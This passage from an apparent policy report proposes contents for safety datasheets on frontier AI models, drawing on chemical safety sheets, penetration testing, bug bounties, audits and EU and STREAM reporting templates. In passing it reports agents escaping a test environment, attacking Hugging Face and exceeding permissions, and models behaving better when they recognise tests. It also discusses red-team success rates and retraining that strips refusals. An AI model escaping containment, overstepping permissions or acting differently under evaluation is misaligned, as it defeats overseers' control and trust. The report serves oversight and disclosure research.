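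The manufacturers' sheets also scored much better on headings and measured values than on sections that require judgement. Headings were excellent on 98% of the sheets, and the section on physical and chemical properties, where the writer copies in measured values such as a boiling point, had all the appropriate information on 76%. But on 56% of the sheets, the first-aid instructions did not properly match the hazards listed two sections earlier. Ho and Tenkate found inadequate proof for a trade-secret claim in about a third of the sample, and the question did not arise for nearly all the others. A mandatory template can make companies fill in every field without making them think about how the fields relate to each other.

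This record weakens the case for an AI datasheet that nobody checks. Chemical companies have a legal duty, an agreed format and well-studied products, and inspectors still find faults in about a third of their sheets. An AI developer would be writing about a new product with far less settled science. But the inspectors could count the faults only because the sheets had fixed fields and a standard to compare them with. BlueGreen Alliance could catch the vinyl chloride error without examining the product or asking the manufacturer for anything, because vinyl chloride is equally hazardous whoever makes it. No equivalent reference list exists for a new AI model, so an outsider would usually have to test the model to find a comparable error in its datasheet.

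### The 16 headings beside an AI model

The table below pairs each heading in a chemical safety sheet with its nearest counterpart for an AI model. The pairings are this report's illustration, not a published standard.

| Chemical heading | Nearest counterpart for an AI model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Name, exact version, developer, intended and forbidden uses | Well, if every update gets its own version number |
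| 2. Hazard(s) identification | Dangerous capabilities and known harmful behaviour | Well as a heading, but there are no agreed hazard classes |
| 3. Composition/information on ingredients | Training data, design, connected tools | Partly, since the ingredients do not reveal the behaviour |
| 4. First-aid measures | Immediate steps for someone the model has harmed | Partly, since the harms are so varied |
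| 5. Fire-fighting measures | Steps to stop an incident in progress, such as cutting off an agent's credentials | Partly, since responders may not control the model |
| 6. Accidental release measures | Response to stolen model files or an agent that leaves its test environment | Well as a heading, though nobody can recall a copied file |
| 7. Handling and storage | Conditions for safe use, protection of the model files | Well |
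| 8. Exposure controls/personal protection | Filters, monitoring, limits on what the model may do | Partly, since there is no measured safe dose |
| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Scores on capability tests | Badly, since scores change with prompts and tools |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Behaviour under attack, after further training or alongside other agents | Badly, since nobody can list all the combinations |
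| 11. Toxicological information | Evidence that the model can cause harm, from tests and incidents | Partly, since test methods are unsettled |
| 12. Ecological information | Energy use, wider effects on society | Partly, since only the energy is easy to measure |
| 13. Disposal considerations | Retiring the model and deleting its files | Well for a model on the developer's own servers, badly for one that users can download |
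| 14. Transport information | Moving model files between sites or companies | Only where the files move |
| 15. Regulatory information | Laws and public commitments that apply | Well |
| 16. Other information, including date of revision | Date, author and record of changes | Well |

The safety datasheet headings that work best for AI identify the product, describe its hazards or give instructions. The heading on accidental release looks more relevant to AI now than it would have a few years ago. Under it, an entry for the model that attacked Hugging Face could have listed whom OpenAI's staff should alert and what they should switch off when an agent escaped. The developer could write such an entry without predicting every way an agent might escape.

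The ninth and tenth headings don't work for AI models because they rely on stable properties that anyone can measure, such as the boiling point of pure benzene, which is about 80°C at normal pressure. A model's test score depends on the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the tester. For example, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) reports a test in which AI models copied information from ten chemical safety sheets into a fixed structure. When only the form of the input changed, Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, got 82% of the entries right from plain text and 73% from the original files.

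A tester could deal with that problem by recording the input format next to the score. Reactivity is harder to deal with. A chemist can write that bleach must not be mixed with acid because chemists have sorted substances into groups that react in known ways. No such grouping exists for the sentences users might type, the software they might connect or the other agents a model might interact with. A chemical manufacturer may also use one sheet for several mixtures with similar contents and hazards. Doing the same for AI models would be dangerous, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals while leaving its name and nearly all its contents the same.

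Updates raise a more practical difficulty, because the chemical rule ties each new sheet to a shipment. Most people use a frontier model over the internet, so nothing is shipped, and the developer can change the filters or hidden instructions overnight. An AI rule would need a different trigger, such as a change that alters a test result or removes a safeguard. Someone other than the developer would also need to notice the change.

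### Security testing in software

Software companies have dealt with products that keep changing for longer than AI developers have, and they use several kinds of outside testing at once. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. The contract lists the systems they may attack, the dates and the forbidden methods. Some testers start with only what a stranger would know, and others receive source code and staff accounts. The company pays for the work and receives the report, and customers see a short summary at most.

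These tests can fail because criminals are not bound by the contract and systems change after the testers leave. In September 2013, assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires regular penetration tests. Before the end of the year, intruders had used a refrigeration contractor's login details to enter Target's network and take about 40 million customers' card details. The certificate covered Target's compliance only at the time of the assessment, and a clean test of an AI model likewise applies only to the checkpoint tested.

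A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw under published rules. Participants usually have the same access as any customer, so the method suits flaws that an ordinary attacker could find. The company pays only for valid reports, so a bounty costs little if nobody finds a flaw. The company also reads the reports first and often decides whether they become public.

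Uber abused that control after hackers took data on about 57 million of its customers and drivers in 2016. It paid the hackers $100,000 through its bounty programme, which made the extortion payment look like payment for routine research. It also had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told the public only a year later. In 2022, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

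Coordinated vulnerability disclosure limits how long a company can keep a flaw secret. A researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days. If the company releases a repair in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. When a flaw affects many companies, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common disclosure date. A public catalogue numbers each flaw so that everyone can tell which one a warning refers to.

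Security researchers don't need to be hired by the company whose product they test, and may be volunteers or work for another company. They report a flaw to the affected company first and make it public after a deadline. The delay protects users while the company fixes the flaw, and the deadline pushes the company to act quickly because the researcher can publish without its consent. AI evaluators who work under contract may have signed away the right to do this, and researchers who test models uninvited may fear legal action.

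Disclosing a security flaw helps only if users act on it. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. The credit-reporting company Equifax did not install the fix on one of its systems. Attackers got in through that system in May and took personal data on about 147 million people.

Some AI failures already fit this system, such as the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and show that the old attack no longer works. The weaknesses UK AISI found in OpenAI's biological safeguards fit less well, because a model trained to refuse one harmful request may still comply when the request is reworded. A fixed publication date is harder to justify for such failures, since the developer may have no complete repair by day 90 and full publication would give attackers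 a working method. A researcher could still publish the problem's existence and severity on that date and withhold the method.

### Boilers, company accounts and banks

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspection was not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. The TÜVs are German inspection organisations that now certify products from cars to medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents this history as a model for AI.

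The association's inspectors could examine the boiler itself. The owners paid for the inspections, and both they and the association needed the results. Most importantly, the association stood to lose money if a boiler it had insured exploded, so it had a reason to be strict with the owners who paid it. An AI evaluator that misses a dangerous capability may lose its reputation, but it does not normally compensate the victims.

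TÜV Rheinland later certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The manufacturer paid for the certification, and regulators and patients relied on it. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits, and the company's staff hid the evidence before they came. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. TÜV had looked mainly at paperwork and procedures, and nobody had checked whether the gel in the implants matched the company's documentation. AI auditors who read a developer's safety policy but never run the model would leave the same gap.

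Enron shows that an audit can fail even when the auditor has good access. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could inspect the energy company's books and question its staff. But Enron paid for the audit opinion that investors and regulators read. It also bought consulting from Andersen, and in 2000 it paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions. Andersen, which had destroyed Enron documents, collapsed in 2002.

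Koivula and Tlaie conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight, and they want a common fund to choose and pay AI assessors. The American response to Enron was more modest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also made the lead partners on each audit change every five years and created a public board to inspect auditors. But companies still paid for their own audits. Lawmakers evidently thought this was acceptable if someone else was watching the auditor. AI evaluators currently have no such inspector.

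Bank examiners are the nearest precedent for embedded evaluators. US regulators station staff permanently at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question employees. The law gives them these powers, so a bank can't end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they don't choose the examiner or negotiate the fees. The results go to the regulator and the bank's management and board. The law generally forbids the bank from publishing them, partly because a bad rating could start a run.

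Keeping examiners permanently on site has not prevented large failures at banks. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a set of derivative trades in 2012, although dozens of federal examiners worked on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from its regulator and that the regulator had missed warning signs. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would face the same difficulty, since working on site does not guarantee access to the right team's records.

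When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the number at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix its problems. Depositors did not know about the findings. Secrecy may have prevented an earlier run, but it also meant that no one outside could press the supervisors to act. Frontier AI developers have no depositors who might start a run, so the bank's failure is an argument for publishing at least the number and severity of unresolved findings against them.

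### What these regimes had that AI lacks

The successful parts of these regimes depended on standards set before any inspection. An EU official can call a sheet non-compliant because the law specifies what it must contain, and an auditor can check accounts against accounting rules. AI evaluators can describe their test conditions on the AEF-1 form, but they have no agreed threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Koivula and Tlaie call for standards on methods and sufficient evidence, followed by accreditation of the assessors. The standards would have to come first because an accreditation body needs them to judge whether assessors are qualified.

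Legal power to demand information is also scarce in AI. A bank examiner can demand a document, and OSHA can obtain a trade secret. OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026) gives its inspectors a common procedure for enforcing the chemical rule. By contrast, most outside testing of frontier models, including the August investigation at OpenAI, depends on the developer's agreement. A regulator with legal power could demand incident logs and test records today, before anyone has agreed on how to measure a model's danger.

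Insurance would be harder to copy. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass credible assessments, which would give developers a financial reason to invite strict testers. They admit that AI accidents may be too large and widespread for this to work as it does for cars, so they also want strong liability laws. The boiler association could insure boilers because an explosion damaged only one brewery, whereas a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and the insurer would receive all their claims at once.

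Inspectors and scientists under the older regimes also had many chances to learn. Boiler inspectors saw hundreds of similar machines and could find out which faults came before an explosion, and toxicologists have studied benzene for generations. But only a few companies train frontier models, each model differs from the last, and developers replace them within months, so evaluators have little time to learn whether a worrying test result predicts real harm.

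## What a safety datasheet for a frontier model would contain

Evaluators have so little time to learn from each model that they depend on records that let other people check their results. A safety datasheet would be one such record. It needs about nine fields: the model's identity, its uses, its dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, any behaviour that goes against its instructions, the remaining risk and the release decision, outside testing, incidents, and updates. Several published templates already cover some of these.

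### Four published templates

The most complete example is the Safety and Security Model Report in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The document is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code send the report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. This part of the code applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, that they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

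The same code has a shorter Model Documentation Form, which covers general-purpose models more widely and appears in full in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per luso dellIA per finalita generali* (2025). The form has tick boxes, recommended word counts and a column for each kind of recipient: the AI Office, national authorities and the companies that build products on the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests that use fixed sets of questions or tasks on chemistry and biology. For each of 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for meeting every requirement. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on badly designed tests can score well if readers can see the flaws.

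Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlines a legal minimum for large developers. They would have to publish a system card with each new model, summarising their tests, the results and the safeguards that their own safety policy requires.

| Field | EU Model Report | EU Documentation Form | STREAM | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Versions and how they differ in risk | Name, versions, dates, proof of authenticity | Exact version tested | Models that the safety policy covers |
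| Uses | Past and expected, including internal | Intended or restricted | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous capabilities | All relevant results, with samples | Not covered | Very detailed, for chemistry and biology | Summary |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limits | Screening of training data only | Those active during the test | Those the safety policy requires |
| Behaviour against instructions | Intended behaviour and tendencies | What training aimed to optimise | Not covered | Only as a risk to assess |
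| Remaining risk and decision | Reasons, and when they would fail | Not covered | Conclusions and disagreements | Certificate of compliance |
| Outside testing | Reports, or reasons for having none | Not covered | Statements on withheld details | Not covered |
| Incidents | In a separate report | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Updates | Log of changes, with reasons | Date and version number | Not covered | New card for a major new capability |

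### Model identity and version

Readers need to know exactly which model a datasheet describes so they can tell whether the test results apply to the one they are using. On the EU form, companies give a unique name, the public versions, the release dates and any earlier model they modified. They also give the authorities evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, a web address is enough, though this is weaker evidence because the company can change what runs there.

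A product name alone may not show whether a model changed between testing and release. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote that they ran OpenAI's risk tests on a near-final checkpoint, while the model card gives figures for the release version, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. Without that footnote, a reader who found different scores could not have told whether the model had changed or someone had made a mistake.

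### Intended and excluded uses

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records needs to know whether the developer intended that use, advised against it or never considered it. The EU form lets a company describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in about 200 words, so a company can list translation and customer support without saying what the model should not be used for. A datasheet should include both lists and mark which uses the tests covered. An entry such as "general assistance" is too vague to help the hospital, and after an accident it lets the developer argue that it never intended that use.

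A datasheet should also cover how the company uses the model internally. In the Model Report, companies describe how they have used the model so far, including to build, supervise or test other models. A regulator could use this to check whether a company is already using a model it considers too risky for customers to develop that model's successor. But companies have to provide the report only when they put a model on the market, so the main model in the Hugging Face attack might never have had one.

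### Dangerous capabilities tested

A government or a biosecurity laboratory would use this field to judge whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. To interpret a score, they need to know whom the company is worried about and what score would be alarming. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text to show that a few sentences are enough to explain this. The imaginary company in their sample is worried about a small group, with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly.

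Before running its laboratory troubleshooting test, the company registered with an outside body how it would interpret the score. A score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has expert skill, and would lead to more tests. Registering the threshold stops the company from choosing a more favorable one after it has seen the score.

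*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 and found that their numbers were accurate but could easily mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how dangerous it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version.

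OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later tested both models in its recommended format, where they must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so there is no sign of concealment. Readers still needed a warning that the easier format might not show a difference between the two models.

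Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan. STREAM requires at least one question with a sample answer, though the company may black out the dangerous parts. The sample by McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the procedure, but readers can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol.

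The EU Model Report requires at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random. A company that picked its own examples could choose ones where the model looks harmless. The random samples go to the AI Office, which can ask for more.

This field needs a separate line for elicitation. The EU code requires elicitation methods that are at least as good as the state of the art and matched to what likely attackers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Such methods include more computing time, better tools and further training. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully described its elicitation.

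### What METR asked OpenAI about gpt-oss

METR reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss before the release, and its requests show which details a specialist needs. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss with further training. It trained its own "malicious" versions in biology and cybersecurity and invited METR and others to criticise the method. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

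Two of the urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because OpenAI's o3, which was close to the company's "High" danger level, had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and reran all the models. It also had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. After this training, gpt-oss still scored below the experts.

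METR also wanted to see whether more computing time would raise the scores. OpenAI supplied graphs of this for one evaluation, where extra computing time made no difference.

Another request was for OpenAI to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have. The published paper describes an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Once a company states this, readers can work out who the test does not cover. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result.

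METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues report that the released model scored 0.0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused to respond. OpenAI then trained it to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, and trained it further in biology. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. A datasheet with only the first score would have made the refusals look like a lack of ability.

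The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR counted this request as partly met and the other five as met. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight.

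### Safeguards and attacks on them

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results for a version that refuses nothing as well as for the version on sale. Readers need both sets of results to distinguish three cases. A model that knows how to make a chemical weapon but refuses nearly every request for help may be safe to offer over the internet if the company guards the model's files, but anyone who could download them could remove the refusals. A model with no such knowledge and weak refusals may be safe to release, but the company should fix the refusals before it builds something more capable. A model with dangerous knowledge and weak refusals should not go on sale.

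Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published about models that are now old. For Gemini 1.5, Google gave only results with safeguards on, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not define the term or report how well the safeguards worked. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests for Llama 3.1, reporting no "meaningful uplift", and readers could not tell whether the tested version had safeguards. DeepSeek's card for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues praise as a precedent.

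They also tested four models of the time. They estimated each model's knowledge from harmless-looking multiple-choice questions on chemistry, and then made 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. A table of capabilities would have shown two similar models, but GPT-4o needed better refusals and o1 mainly needed protection against theft and retraining. The sample was small, and the multiple-choice questions were only a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which outsiders could not get.

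Refusals are worth testing even if a company argues that lacking dangerous knowledge is enough to make its model safe, however rarely it refuses. Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals now shows whether the same safeguards will work on the next model. I think a better reason is that elicitation is never complete, so the company may be wrong about what the model knows.

The final EU code requires the comparison that Bowen and colleagues want between the risk from the fully elicited model and the risk with safeguards in place. Companies must include this comparison in the Model Report and describe each safeguard's limits. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

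A vague entry in this field usually leaves out how hard anyone tried to break the safeguards. "Robust safeguards" could mean that experts spent months trying to break them or that an employee tested them with twenty questions.

### Zero successes in 60 attempts

Suppose that testers make 60 attempts to get dangerous biological help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)^60. The highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

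(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If testers see no successes in 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9%, which is consistent with up to about 49 successes in 1,000 similar attempts. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still see no successes in 60 attempts about 55% of the time. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the upper bound to 0.1%.

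Even these figures rely on assumptions that are rarely true of attacks. Testers often try many wordings of the same idea. If the 60 attempts consisted of six ideas with ten wordings each, and an idea either works or doesn't, the testers have run only six trials. The upper bound on the share of ideas that work then rises to about 39%.

The 4.9% describes this set of attempts and does not predict how often criminals will succeed. Determined attackers study each refusal, change their approach and keep going after a contract tester would have stopped. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the success rate may jump from near zero to something much higher, as it did for CAISI's testers with ChatGPT Agent. The rate could also be lower than the testers', because most people who misuse a model have less skill and patience than professional testers.

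A poor entry for this test, on an invented model, might read:

> External experts red-teamed the model extensively for biological misuse and found no meaningful uplift. Robust safeguards protect against remaining risks.

A good entry for the same test would be longer:

> Six outside biologists attacked version 3.1.4, the release version, for ten working days in March with all safeguards on. They had ordinary customer access, except that we exempted them from account bans. Each made ten attempts to get working instructions for one of 20 laboratory steps that novices find hard. Two independent graders counted an attempt as a success if the answer would have let a novice complete the step. None of the 60 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 4.9%, but they were not independent, because the testers used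 about six basic methods. Nobody tried automated attacks or further training. A helpful-only version gave the same testers working instructions for 13 of the 20 steps, so our assessment depends on the safeguards. We will withdraw the assessment if anyone shows us a method that works repeatedly. The testers asked for four more weeks, which we declined because of the release date.

The good entry shows that the model has dangerous knowledge, that theft of its files would be serious, and that nobody has tried some obvious attacks. A government testing body could start with those attacks. The poor entry could describe the same model, but a reader would learn none of this from it.

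### Behaviour against instructions

This field would help a customer decide how much freedom to give an agent, such as whether it may change files or spend money without a person's approval. It needs to state how the developer wants the model to behave, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a surprising action was a fault. In the Model Report, companies set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI already describes intended behaviour in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in Claude's Constitution.

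A datasheet has to describe the model's intended behaviour and count the departures from it. "The model reliably follows instructions" may be true of short tasks with a clear answer but false of long tasks that the model cannot finish, like those many agents had in the July attack. A useful entry would give the number of long, unsupervised tasks in the test, how many were impossible, and how often the agent exceeded its permissions. It would also state how the testers checked whether the model behaved better because it recognised the test. The EU code already requires testers to minimise deception by the model during evaluations.

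### Remaining risk and the decision

In the Model Report, the developer explains in detail why it accepted the risk and went ahead, including its safety margins. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. A regulator can later check whether any of those conditions have arisen. For example, if a company wrote that its argument depends on nobody being able to retrain the model, and it then offers customers a retraining service, the regulator can ask whether the argument still holds.

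STREAM adds two details that companies may find uncomfortable: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Without them, a company could write "the benefits outweigh the risks" after a single afternoon of review, or despite an objection from its own head of biosecurity, and readers wouldn't know.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would certify that it had complied with its own safety policy. A false certificate could bring penalties, which is an advantage over an unsigned paragraph. But readers still wouldn't learn whether the policy was strict enough, which is Bogen's complaint about state laws.

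The missing thresholds for gpt-oss belong in this field. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, so it suggests that developers instead update the thresholds regularly and share each update before running the evaluations that depend on it. OpenAI may well have set sensible thresholds for gpt-oss in advance, but without the numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether a model passed easily or narrowly.

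### Outside testing done and refused

Readers need the names of outside testers, the dates of their work, the access they had and what they found to decide how much weight the testing deserves. "External experts tested the model" can describe a month with a helpful-only version or SecureBio's four days with Astra. The Model Report covers most of this. In it, companies describe the access and resources they gave outside evaluators, explain why they chose those evaluators and attach any available reports. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within confidentiality obligations. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify that.

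The Model Report has no field for the tests and access that a developer refused. A developer could turn down three evaluators with demanding requests, accept a fourth with modest ones and still fill in every field. A datasheet should list each serious request, the developer's answer and the reason for it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a partial example by listing reviewers' recommendations that the company did not adopt, with its reasons. Reviewers wanted every evaluation to generate several answers and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly run such experiments elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything. Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. Readers can compare these reasons because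 OpenAI published them. The second looks stronger, since the first relies on a prediction of "limited expected additional gains" that the declined experiments would have tested.

### Incidents

Customers need to know whether a model has already caused harm, so that they can change passwords, restrict an agent's permissions or stop using it. The EU code has a usable list of contents for serious incident reports, although companies send these to the authorities and keep them separate from the Model Report. Each report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response. It also analyses the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's actions and any safeguards that failed. The drafters wanted companies to collect this information continuously, because logs are often scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices a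 problem.

A datasheet should give the dates and chain of events for each incident. OpenAI could have truthfully summarized its early July repair as "We identified and resolved a security issue during testing," but readers would not have learned that the escapes began in May or known to ask what had changed since to stop them. A datasheet should also include near misses. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents, and the May escape might not have qualified because nobody had yet identified a victim. Near misses can still oblige a company to update its Model Report.

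### Update history

Customers who have approved a model need to know whether it has changed since. Companies keep a log in the Model Report of how and why they changed the document, with dates and version numbers. They must update the report if something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as new tools, further training, an incident or a better method of testing. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before the new version goes on the market. For their most capable models, they also send a new report at least every six months unless, for example, nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

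Old versions of a datasheet matter as much as the latest one, because investigators may need to know what a company was claiming about its model when an accident happened. Companies that sign the code keep earlier versions of the Model Documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would publish new documentation for a new model or a substantial new capability. A company that loosened a filter because customers complained about refusals would have added no capability, so it could keep the old card, with test results from the stricter filter. A change log entry that read "Various safety and performance improvements" would also hide the change. The log should name each safeguard the company weakened or removed and state whether anyone repeated the test attacks afterwards.

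## Who should see which information, and when

A change log that lists each weakened safeguard helps customers, but attackers can also use it to decide where to start. Much of a safety datasheet raises the same problem. If a developer wrote only a public version, that version would have to leave out everything that could help the most dangerous reader.

Some test results are information hazards, meaning that publishing them could help someone cause harm, such as the exact wording that got past a model's refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body for frontier developers, also describes attention hazards. Even a report without instructions may draw people's attention to a biological threat they had not considered.

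Developers also have trade secrets. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) notes that companies may treat even the dates of a training run as sensitive, because rivals could use them to guess when a model will come out. Companies have often said their training data is sensitive too. Belfield also mentions the allegation that openness about data would give copyright holders evidence for lawsuits. That possible motive is a reason to have someone check claims of secrecy.

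Details of how a company guards its model files could help a thief. Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments, and give the specifics only to trusted bodies such as its home government.

### Disclosure by audience

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Governments would receive all of it, including how a company trains its models and which ones it is training now. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. For example, a report to a competitor would describe what a model did in an incident but leave out the model's design and training data.

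Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own. This would give them a reason to join and stop a company from learning about its rivals' failures while hiding its own. Kolt and colleagues would also let companies remove their names from reports to competitors and experts, though readers might guess the company from the tests. Governments would see the names. Some companies already have a formal agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025.

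The scheme depends on governments that can keep the information safe, understand it and act on it independently. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that this will take time and skilled staff. They suggest sending biological information to a specialist biosecurity agency, so that no single office has to understand everything.

Trade secrets are also hard to separate from safety information. A better way to train a model to refuse harmful requests is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and Kolt and colleagues do not say exactly where to draw the line. The distinction can be narrow. In their biosecurity example, only the government would see the full list of biology data used in training, but experts and other developers would learn whether the company had left out papers on dangerous research.

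### One biological evaluation, five versions

The invented model from the sample entry in the previous section withstood all 60 attacks, although its helpful-only version gave instructions for 13 of the 20 laboratory steps tested. Suppose someone later finds a wording that gets the release version to give instructions for one of those steps.

The table divides this evaluation among audiences broadly as Kolt and colleagues and the Forum suggest. Neither proposal treats customers as a separate audience, so the customer row is an extrapolation from the decisions customers need to make.

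| Audience | What it would receive | What it would not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The question, the method in outline, the testers' expertise, the version, one example with the pathogen blacked out, overall results and limits | The list of steps, the wording that works |
| Customers | The public version, plus which safeguards their product includes and which changes would weaken them | The same details |
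| Vetted experts | The full threat model (who might attack and how), detailed methods, elicitation and analysis | The full list of training data, the wording until the company fixes the flaw |
| Other developers | The experts' version, if they report their own results | The model's design and training methods, the wording until the company fixes the flaw |
| Government | All of the above, plus the biology data used in training and the wording that works | Nothing relevant to the risk |

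The Forum would let a company share the working method more widely once it had fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, the company could tell trusted experts that a flaw exists without naming the model or the method.

The proposals differ on who should see the details of elicitation. The Forum puts them in its middle tier, for trusted networks, although it reports that many experts wanted them published. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a full description in the public report. They allow a company to withhold hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. Their arrangement is better because readers at least learn that someone outside the company has seen the withheld details. The Forum also suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation, which would help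 readers judge a low score without giving an attacker a method.

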